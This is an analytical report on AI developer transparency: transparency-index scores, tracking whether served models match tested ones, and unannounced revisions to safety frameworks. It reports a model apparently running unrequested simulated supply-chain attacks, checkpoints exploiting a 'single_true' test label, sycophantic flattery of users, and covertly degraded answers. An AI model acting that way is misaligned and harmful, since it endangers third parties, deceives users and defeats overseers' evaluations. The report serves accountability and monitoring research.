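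Stanford CRFM asked 23 companies to report on themselves for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Seven agreed, or 30%, down from 74% the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers compiled reports from public material for six companies that they considered too important to leave out, using an AI agent to help find information and checking its findings by hand. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects all 13 reports.

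| Company and model | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Who compiled the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba-1.6 | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | −14 | Company |
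| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | New | Researchers |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | New | Researchers |
| Mistral, Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney, Midjourney V7 | 14 | New | Researchers |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | New | Researchers |

The average is 40.69. The paper gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in places, but only the figures in the table produce that average. The scores are for models that were current in May 2025, so they don't directly measure Astra or Fable 5.1.

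The total is also an imprecise measure for judging safety claims, because a company can earn points for disclosing its water use or organisation chart. Only five indicators deal with the model's risks. On those, OpenAI and Anthropic match AI21 Labs at 60%, while Google scored 20% and xAI zero. Four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) got the point for testing risks before release and publishing the results at release. Only IBM published enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests of its model's capabilities. OpenAI suspected this kind of overlap in Astra's ExploitBench score.

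All 13 companies got the point for publishing a log of changes to the model, but six, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no system for numbering and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues point out that customers of these six companies may struggle to make sure they are using the right version.

### Why the average fell

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the previous edition, scored 14 developers on the original indicators, and their average was 58. Most of the 17-point drop since then comes from the changed list of companies rather than a retreat across the industry.

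The nine companies in both editions averaged 49 in 2025, and the changes in the table imply that they averaged about 55 in 2024, a fall of 5 or 6 points. The five developers that dropped out had scored above the 2024 average, and losing them lowered the overall average by about 3 more points. Adding four newcomers, which averaged 21.5, lowered it by another 8 or 9. So about two-thirds of the overall fall would have happened even if no company's score had changed.

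The way the researchers gathered information also changed. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and a company that writes its own report can disclose information that no search would find. Across the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average score fell by less than 2 points, because large gains at IBM and Writer nearly offset losses at the other five.

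Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine stayed the same. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained for. Stricter scoring lowers scores even when companies disclose the same information as before. To measure this effect, someone would have to re-score the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules.

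Some of the decline is still real. Wan and colleagues also compared what companies disclosed on the same topics in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and no longer described what the model may and may not do, as it had for Llama 2. The evidence supports a decline at several large companies, most clearly Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the typical developer became 17 points less transparent in a year.

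### Complete is not the same as accurate

The Index measures whether a company has disclosed something, so a false answer in the right form would earn the same point as a true one. IBM got credit for stating that its model cost about $10 million to build, but the scoring process didn't include auditing IBM's accounts. A company can earn some points without disclosing the fact in question. For example, if it doesn't know its energy use because it rents its computers, it can score by saying so and naming the supplier that does know.

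The HealthBench scores in Astra's card were wrong from 3 to 22 September, but the card would have looked equally complete on any checklist of disclosures before and after the correction. OpenAI found a subtler fault in a test of whether models can pick out the one protein in five that binds to its target. The test was supposed to hide the fact that there was only one, but some interim checkpoints inferred it from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". OpenAI noticed this by reading transcripts of the test, disclosed it and retired the test. An outsider with only the published score would have had no reason to doubt it.

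## Whether the model that was tested is the model in use

A developer can report its tests accurately in a system card, yet two months later customers may not know whether they are using the model that was tested. Customers choose a model by name, and the developer can change almost everything about the model without changing the name.

### One name, several systems

Programs use a commercial model through an API, the developer's interface for software, and each request includes a model name. The name may be a dated snapshot, which the developer promises to keep tied to one checkpoint, or an alias, which the developer can point to a newer checkpoint at any time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to DeepSeek-V3-0324 in the summer of 2025. OpenAI offered a filter for harmful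 text under the name "text-moderation-latest", which doesn't show the version's age. Dai and colleagues dated it by sending it inputs from an earlier study and finding that the outputs matched those recorded in July 2024.

A developer can further train the model behind an alias or a chat app and replace the old checkpoint with the new one. It can also keep the checkpoint and rewrite the system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on the social network X got a model with a modified system prompt. The developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. A developer can also add or tighten a filter, so that the same checkpoint writes an answer but the user never sees it. And it can route some requests to a different model.

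A dated snapshot keeps an API customer on the same checkpoint, but the filters or the servers may still change. People who use a chat app usually can't choose a snapshot.

Developers announce only some of these changes. A redirected name is easy to log, and Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, recorded in its public changelog that on 29 January 2026 it had redirected the name of one Mistral model to an entirely different one. OpenAI announces new ChatGPT checkpoints in release notes, though it has conceded that the notes sometimes contained too little information. Anthropic notifies users of Claude Fable 5 on screen when it passes a biology or cybersecurity request to a less powerful model. Developers disclose changes to filters and system prompts less consistently. When OpenAI blocked certain prompts to GPT-5 for safety reasons in 2025, the API returned an error code that Dai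 and colleagues couldn't find in OpenAI's documentation, and xAI explained the changes to Grok's system prompts only after users had encountered them.

### How much the configuration matters

The ARC Prize Foundation runs a set of interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the task to the model and handles its replies. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the Foundation treats its score as the like-for-like figure. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view over a long task. Both scores are correct, but a press release that gave either without naming the harness would mislead some readers.

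Safety results also depend on the test set-up. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of Astra that it had tested with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which filter hacking requests, switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software it relies on.

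The result shows that the pre-release model could carry out such an attack and sometimes did so unprompted, more often than its predecessor under the same conditions. This matters if OpenAI grants a customer lighter safeguards, or if someone steals or jailbreaks the model. The result doesn't show how often the public product would do the same. The filters might stop an attack halfway, or they might miss it if their designers were thinking of dangerous requests from people rather than attacks the model starts by itself. Only repeating the runs on the released checkpoint with the filters on would show how often the public product attacks.

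Turning off a model's step-by-step reasoning can reverse the result of a safety test. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. He tested whether the copies had become more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. When they reasoned before answering, copies trained on advice that was up to three-quarters harmful behaved like a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same copies got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan used two small models and damaged them on purpose, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. But operators shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and most of these copies would have passed a test run with reasoning on.

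### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the following year released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness under the same name. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised virtually any idea, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes, and users reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

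The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. The company had combined several changes in one update that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

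| Date in 2025 | What ChatGPT users got under the name GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Until 24 April | The earlier version |
| 24–25 April | The earlier or the new version, as the rollout proceeded |
| 25–27 April | The new version |
| Late on 27 April | The new version with an altered system prompt |
| 28–29 April | A mixture, as OpenAI restored the earlier version |
| By 2 May | The earlier version |

During the rollback, the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had also depended on their subscription. *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that on 29 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that free users already had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day. A researcher who tested "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" in the last week of April could have been testing one of at least three configurations, and two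 researchers with different subscriptions could have reached different results without either making a mistake.

OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It publishes system cards for what it calls "big new launches", and this update wasn't one. (California law now imposes duties when an update produces a "substantially modified" model, which is a separate test from OpenAI's.) OpenAI later promised to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations, and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

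Users caught this change within days because it was obvious, but they might well have missed one a tenth as large. They could not have found out about the thumbs-up signal.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. One paragraph of the card described a restriction on requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Fable would still respond to these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective, and this would be "not visible to the user". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

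*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage of the card in which Anthropic gave its reasons for the restriction. Anthropic argued that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, but enforcing this technically, it wrote, "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". By itself, this reasoning supports a visible restriction just as well as a hidden one. The reason for hiding it is presumably that a rule-breaker who sees a refusal will rephrase the request, while one who gets a mediocre answer may not realise that anything is wrong.

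Honest users wouldn't realise it either, and they objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models for his work in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. By the next day Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the safeguards visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic kept the restriction, and warned that the filter might catch more harmless requests by mistake as it refined the classifiers. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals entirely.

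Anthropic had disclosed the policy but hidden each use of it, and hiding the uses undermined independent testing. An evaluator who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research through the public API couldn't have known whether a low score came from the model or from the safeguard. Such a score might well have reassured people about a capability that safety frameworks treat as dangerous.

People learned of the safeguard because someone read the card, and general monitoring would probably have missed it. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, an outsider who sends 1,000 typical prompts has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰) of triggering it at least once, and would then have to notice that one answer was worse than it should have been.

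### Counting refusals

If the developer has not announced a change to the model, outsiders can check for one by sending the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers. Refusals are easy to count, but the comparison requires larger samples than one might expect.

Suppose a model refuses 10% of a certain kind of request, and an auditor wants to know whether an update has raised the rate to 15%. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, looks for a change in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise if it is real (statisticians call this 80% power). The midpoint of the two rates is 12.5%, and the number of prompts for each version is

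n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875) + 0.8416 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85))² / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 686.

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.8416 from the 80% power. Small changes take many more prompts to detect because the gap is squared in the denominator, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of prompts.

The 686 prompts must also be independent. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each of his questions and warns that they aren't six separate pieces of evidence, because a model that refuses one wording will tend to refuse the others. If the correlation between paraphrases were 0.5, the auditor would need 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 times as many prompts, or about 2,400. The auditor can usually reduce this number by asking both versions the same questions and comparing their answers to each one, instead of comparing two separate samples.

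Dai and colleagues built the largest public example of this approach, a system called AI Watchman. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They sorted these topics into 52 categories and collected 3,121 related Wikipedia pages, freezing each at one revision to keep the test material constant. Every two weeks the system sends each page, preceded by "repeat after me:", to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek. It tests DeepSeek in Chinese as well as English. It counts a reply as a refusal if it contains an error code or a listed phrase, such as "I can't repeat", and plots the refusal rates on a public website. It also sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation filter every week.

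Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, and GPT-5's lower rate fits OpenAI's own description of the model. But the monitor also detected changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the abortion pages to refusing 20%.

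These percentages are based on small counts. The 20% for abortion was two pages. The Israel topic probably also has about ten pages, which would mean refusals there rose from two to six. If borderline pages are equally likely to flip either way, four flips will all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight, and AI Watchman follows 421 topics, so there are many opportunities for such a shift to appear. GPT-4.1 was also inconsistent on 173 of the 3,121 pages over the whole period, refusing them in some rounds and repeating them in others.

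Dai and colleagues knew this and investigated the abortion result, which had by then appeared in GPT-4.1 too. They sent the page "Abortion" another 100 times and got 88 open refusals and 12 evasive ones. "History of abortion" got 100 refusals out of 100, "Anti-abortion movements", which the model had not refused in any earlier round, got 75, and an unrelated control page, "Skilled worker", got none. They concluded that refusals had probably increased. That seems fair, but they had only single tries from before the change to compare with. They don't report a similar check for Israel, so the evidence there is much weaker.

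Refusal rates measured at different times may not be comparable. GPT-5 phrased its refusals so differently from GPT-4.1 that the AI Watchman team needed an almost entirely new list of phrases to detect them. AI Watchman also leaves evasive replies out of its refusal rates, so a model that starts giving bland summaries instead of declining will appear to refuse less. From 15 August 2025, the team shortened pages that the models had rejected as too long and tried them again, which by itself could lower the rates after that date.

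Cost limits how much repeated testing can help. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly runs would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in API fees. Repeating everything 100 times would cost more than a million dollars a year.

### Reading the probabilities

Cheaper methods look for small changes in how the model chooses words, regardless of the content of its answers. Before producing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the prompt "x", ask for a single token, and record these log probabilities. The values vary even when the model has not changed, partly because other customers' requests share the same hardware. The researchers therefore average many readings from each period and take the mean difference across tokens. To judge whether a difference exceeds the normal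 variation, they can pool the readings, repeatedly split them into two groups at random, and count how often the gap is at least as large.

In controlled tests on 290 altered copies of five open models, this method detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year for each endpoint (one model served by one provider), compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

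An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard way to limit false alarms, which is to compute a running statistic and raise the alarm the first time it exceeds a threshold, chosen so that alarms are rare while the model stays the same. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used a very high threshold, flagging a change only when the statistic was 12 standard deviations above its recent average and the log probabilities had shifted by more than 1 on average. A shift of 1 corresponds to multiplying or dividing a token's probability by about 2.7.

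They used that rule to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered the alarm, which is some evidence that pinned versions can remain free of large changes. The method works only where the API returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

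*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from its output text alone. The method sets the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that it should always choose its most probable token. It then searches for prompts on which two tokens are so nearly tied that the answer still flips between them. A tiny change in the model's weights will usually break the tie and stop the flipping.

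The researchers sampled each tied prompt 50 times at the start and three times at each later check. A single prompt would be unreliable, since three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time. With five prompts, all five would do this in only about one check in a thousand. They also counted a change only if the pattern had held for at least four days and then stayed different for at least as long. Over 23 days of daily checks, they found 8 lasting changes among 53 endpoints. One was the Mistral redirection that Together AI had logged, so at least that detection was correct.

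### Honest providers differ from one another

Customers who buy access through a reseller also face the risk that it may bill them for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. Several 2026 papers test for this, with more attention to false alarms than earlier work. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers serve the same model in different ways, so a test that flags every difference will wrongly identify them as cheating. Its method kept the false-alarm rate at or below 6.9% across 26 honest endpoints. When a provider used a substitute model for a tenth of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

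*KBF* (2026) reports a cleaner result with a method that identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. The method caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine controls. But with only 16 controls, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

The prompt can determine whether a test detects a swapped model. A provider can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing each weight with less precision. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares a small model at 16 bits per weight with the same model at 4 bits. On a prompt that allowed many different answers, its test flagged 42% of the 4-bit replies, and if a provider swapped a tenth of its traffic, about 72 queries would be enough to detect it. On a more constrained prompt, the test flagged 6%, barely above the 5% false-positive rate, and the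 swap was undetectable.

KBF compares the reseller with the developer's official API. It can't detect a change made by the developer, because the official API then changes too. An outsider who wants to check the developer needs recordings from before the change, and so has to start recording before there is any reason for suspicion.

### From a change to its cause

All these methods compare outputs, and very different causes can produce the same outputs. In the earlier example, any of three changes could have produced the rise in refusals from 10% to 15% that the auditor saw. The developer may have retrained the model to be more cautious. It may have left the model alone and added a filter that blocks one in 18 of the requests the model would have answered. Or it may have begun routing a tenth of the traffic to another model that refuses 60% of the time.

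A model's output can change without anyone deciding to change its behaviour. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An outsider who noticed the decline could easily have thought that Anthropic had switched to a cheaper model. In one of the 37 cases from the log-probability study, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converted text into tokens.

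The timing of a change in a model's behavior is poor evidence of its cause. Dai and colleagues point out that the abortion refusals appeared in the week when Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication, and that the Israel refusals coincided with news of ceasefire negotiations, but they say they can only speculate about a link. With 421 topics, many chosen because they are contentious, a monitor will often find a news story that coincides with a change in its data.

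Using two kinds of monitor can narrow down why a model's behavior changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues were recording GPT-4.1's token probabilities in August 2025, and they report no change at any OpenAI endpoint during their study. If their tracking covered the days when GPT-4.1's refusals rose, it is less likely that OpenAI replaced the whole model. A filter that reacts to particular subjects could still explain the rise, since the prompt "x" would never trigger it. The rise could also have come from a modest update that fell short of the 12-deviation threshold, or from chance.

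Providers could settle such questions from their own records. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers whether the suspected changes had happened and what they were. Fireworks AI and xAI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it regularly makes changes.

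## How much of a safety framework's revision is announced

When a provider won't discuss a suspected change to its model, outsiders can do little to confirm it, because they can't inspect the weights. Safety frameworks are easier to check because developers usually keep the old version online with the new one and publish some account of the differences. Zhu compared all three for seven developers in "Silent Revision" and found that the developers' accounts leave out a good deal of what changed.

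### What a snapshot score misses

Most assessments of safety frameworks score the version in force at the time. The most thorough, published by Stelling and colleagues in December 2025, scored twelve developers from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The criteria are demanding, but most developers could have scored far higher by copying one another, since a company with the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%.

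These scores go out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026, so the 34% applies to promises that Anthropic no longer makes. Rescoring the new text would help only partly, because a developer that tightened its security rules and loosened its testing rules could get the same total as before.

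Stelling and colleagues recorded changes that two companies made to their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI had committed to having outside experts try to break its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may also provide" such experts with unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's framework had named three internal councils that oversaw its decisions, but the revised version replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". The researchers lowered both companies' scores on the affected criteria. They noted that a company may weaken its public text while maintaining or even improving its internal practice, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned a lesson or relaxed a standard unless it provides a changelog and its reasons.

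### What counts as a change, and as an announcement

Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks (43 files) and whatever each developer had published about each revision. Seven developers had issued more than one labelled version, for a total of 19 revisions. Zhu traced 12 of these in full. Another five came with redlines, which need separate treatment, and the remaining two were Anthropic's revision from version 2.0 to 2.1 and DeepMind's from 1.0 to 2.0.

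Zhu compared individual commitments, meaning statements in which the developer binds itself to some practice, however weakly. "We will test" and "we may test" both count, as does "we test", which Zhu treats as a full-strength promise because companies usually write standing policies in the present tense. For each commitment in the old version, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the new one, then searched the new version for commitments that had no counterpart in the old one.

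A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, the threshold or trigger that activates it, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Strength has four levels, from strongest to weakest: "must" and "will"; "intend" and "aim"; "may" and "consider"; and "recommend". DeepMind wrote that its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" through further testing. It later changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary", a drop of two levels. Rewording at the same strength and moving a paragraph don't count as material changes.

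Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. If so, the change is announced, as it is if the developer described a recognisable group of commitments and said which way the group had moved. A change is partly announced if the developer mentioned the commitment or its group without giving the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft, for example, went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve, and described this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence". If the account mentions neither the commitment nor its group, the change is silent. Zhu uses "silent" to describe what a reader can see and does not imply anything about motive.

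If A, P and S are the numbers of announced, partly announced and silent changes in a revision, and M = A + P + S is the number of material changes, there are two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

A change that the developer only vaguely hinted at counts as announced in the lenient rate but not in the strict rate. The difference between the two rates, P / M, is the share of changes that readers could find only by following up on a vague hint and searching the text themselves.

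### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025, with a changelog of twelve numbered items. Zhu found 42 material changes between the two versions. Thirty weakened or removed a commitment, two strengthened one, and ten added a new one. OpenAI announced 18 of the changes, partly announced 14, and did not announce 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is (10 + 14) / 42 = 0.57. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 10 / 42 = 0.24.

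OpenAI stated plainly in item 11 of its announced changes that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It didn't mention a new footnote on models it makes by shrinking or further training an existing one. Under that footnote, these models will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the original is below the High threshold.

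OpenAI's changelog also omits a change that directly affects outside oversight. In the beta version, OpenAI promised to keep enabling external research and government access to its releases, so that testing would go deeper. The nearest equivalent in version 2 is a clause on third-party evaluation that leaves the decision to OpenAI. A researcher who relied on the changelog would have thought the earlier promise still stood.

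### Eight revisions compared

Eight of the twelve traced revisions came with an account from the developer.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
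| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Of 392 material changes, 252 were silent on the strict reading (64%, 95% confidence interval 59 to 69%) and 118 on the lenient one (30%, 95% confidence interval 26 to 35%). Developers gave no hint of three changes in ten, and for another third they gave a hint that most readers would have had trouble following up.

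The result depends on how finely one divides a document, since a changelog entry about a whole section may not identify each promise in it. Zhu repeated the count by section, treating a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The strict rate of unannounced changes fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Someone checking a particular promise should probably use the higher figures from the original count, because an announcement about another promise in the same section doesn't show whether that one changed.

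The total excludes xAI, which revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes. Zhu leaves xAI's rate undefined, which makes the industry look more transparent. Those four revisions contained 88 material changes, and counting them as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71%.

There is no sign yet that legal duties have helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions that developers completed before California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026, and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are far too few to say that the law made no difference. No one has measured the same rate in another regulated industry, so it isn't clear whether 64% is unusually high.

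### Four forms of account

Zhu classifies revisions by whether they came with a redline, an itemised changelog, a narrative post or no account. Narrative posts had a strict rate of 70% and itemised changelogs 61%. To test whether the form explained the gap, Zhu reassigned the labels "narrative" and "itemised" among the eight revisions in all 56 possible ways. The gap was at least as large in 13% of these reassignments, so chance could easily have produced it.

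Zhu puts more weight on how many separate items a developer lists. Revisions with more items tended to have lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58. With only eight revisions, the correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.74 to meet the usual standard of significance. It shrinks to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover. Changelogs with the same number of items can also disclose very different shares of the changes. Microsoft and DeepMind each published one with six items and roughly 300 words, but Microsoft's identified three of 21 material changes, while DeepMind's, for version 3.1, identified 14 of 27.

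One of Zhu's main claims is that every form of account except the redline fails to identify most of the material changes. This is true of each form on average, with itemised changelogs identifying 39% of changes and narrative posts 30%, but the DeepMind changelog identified 52% in 358 words. A short changelog can do better than the averages suggest if its writer is specific.

Redlines score zero by construction. A redline shows every change in wording, so Zhu counts every material change as announced, and P and S are both zero. Only Anthropic publishes redlines, for version 2.2 and for versions 3.1 to 3.4. (Zhu's text gives this as five of seven revisions, but Anthropic lists nine versions, which makes eight.)

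To test the assumption, Zhu separately traced the redlined revision from 3.0 to 3.1. It contained five material changes, all of them marked. Four weakened a commitment and one was an addition. On its policy page, Anthropic had described two clarifications, which it thought did not significantly change the substance, and some smaller style edits. Someone who read only the prose accounts would have missed all or part of two material changes, one to how Anthropic uses staff feedback on its Risk Reports and the other to which internal models those reports must cover.

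The score of zero is still somewhat generous. For changelogs and posts, Zhu requires the reader to learn which way a commitment moved, and Anthropic published nothing that states the direction of those two changes. Under that rule, the strict rate would be 2 / 5, or 40%. But a redline shows the old and new wording together, so a careful reader can often work out the direction, which isn't possible from a changelog alone. Redlines work best for small revisions. A redline of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text followed by new text, and readers would have to match the old commitments to the new ones themselves.

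### Do developers say less about weakening?

Across the twelve traced revisions, Zhu counted 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or to a list of recommendations. Leaving out any one developer gives a share between 67% and 78%. Zhu counted commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another as weakened, and without those mixed cases the share is 70%.

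These figures leave out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, about 48% of all changes would be weakenings. Developers have mostly weakened the existing commitments they changed, but they have also added a fair number of new ones.

Zhu's more troubling claim is that developers announce weakenings less often than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) were unannounced, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). The odds of a change going unannounced were about twice as high for weakenings. Zhu reports p = 0.022, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the direction of the change made no difference.

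The gap almost disappears if vague mentions count as announcements. Developers gave no hint of 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings (odds ratio 1.15, p = 0.74). When they did mention a change, they were more often vague about a weakening than about a strengthening.

The significance test also assumes that the changes are independent, which they aren't. One team writes each changelog, and if it writes in generalities, dozens of changes count as partly announced at once. Zhu allows for this clustering when comparing the forms of account but not when testing direction. A cruder check treats each revision as one observation. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, and if direction made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 7% of the time. Some of the seven are also weak evidence. In Anthropic's version 3.0, 77% of weakenings and 75%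 of strengthenings were silent, and the second figure is based on only four strengthenings.

DeepMind's version 3.1 accounts for about half of the 18-point gap between the shares of weakenings and strengthenings that were silent. None of its six weakenings was fully announced, while eight of its ten strengthenings were. Without that revision, 69% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings were silent. New commitments were silent 62% of the time, and counting them as strengthenings narrows the original gap to 10 points.

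Zhu considers two explanations. The first is what Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* launch decision calls "structural secrecy", in which specialisation prevents any part of an organisation from seeing the whole. If this is the cause, the people who write a changelog record the changes they know about and miss the rest. But this doesn't explain why weakenings should be announced less openly, so Zhu prefers the second explanation, decoupling, in which an organisation's formal display is separate from its real work. The evidence for a gap seems too weak to choose between them. A developer that thinks of a revision as making its rules "less prescriptive" may write exactly that and believe it has been open, even though readers can't tell which rules it means.

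### Who did the coding

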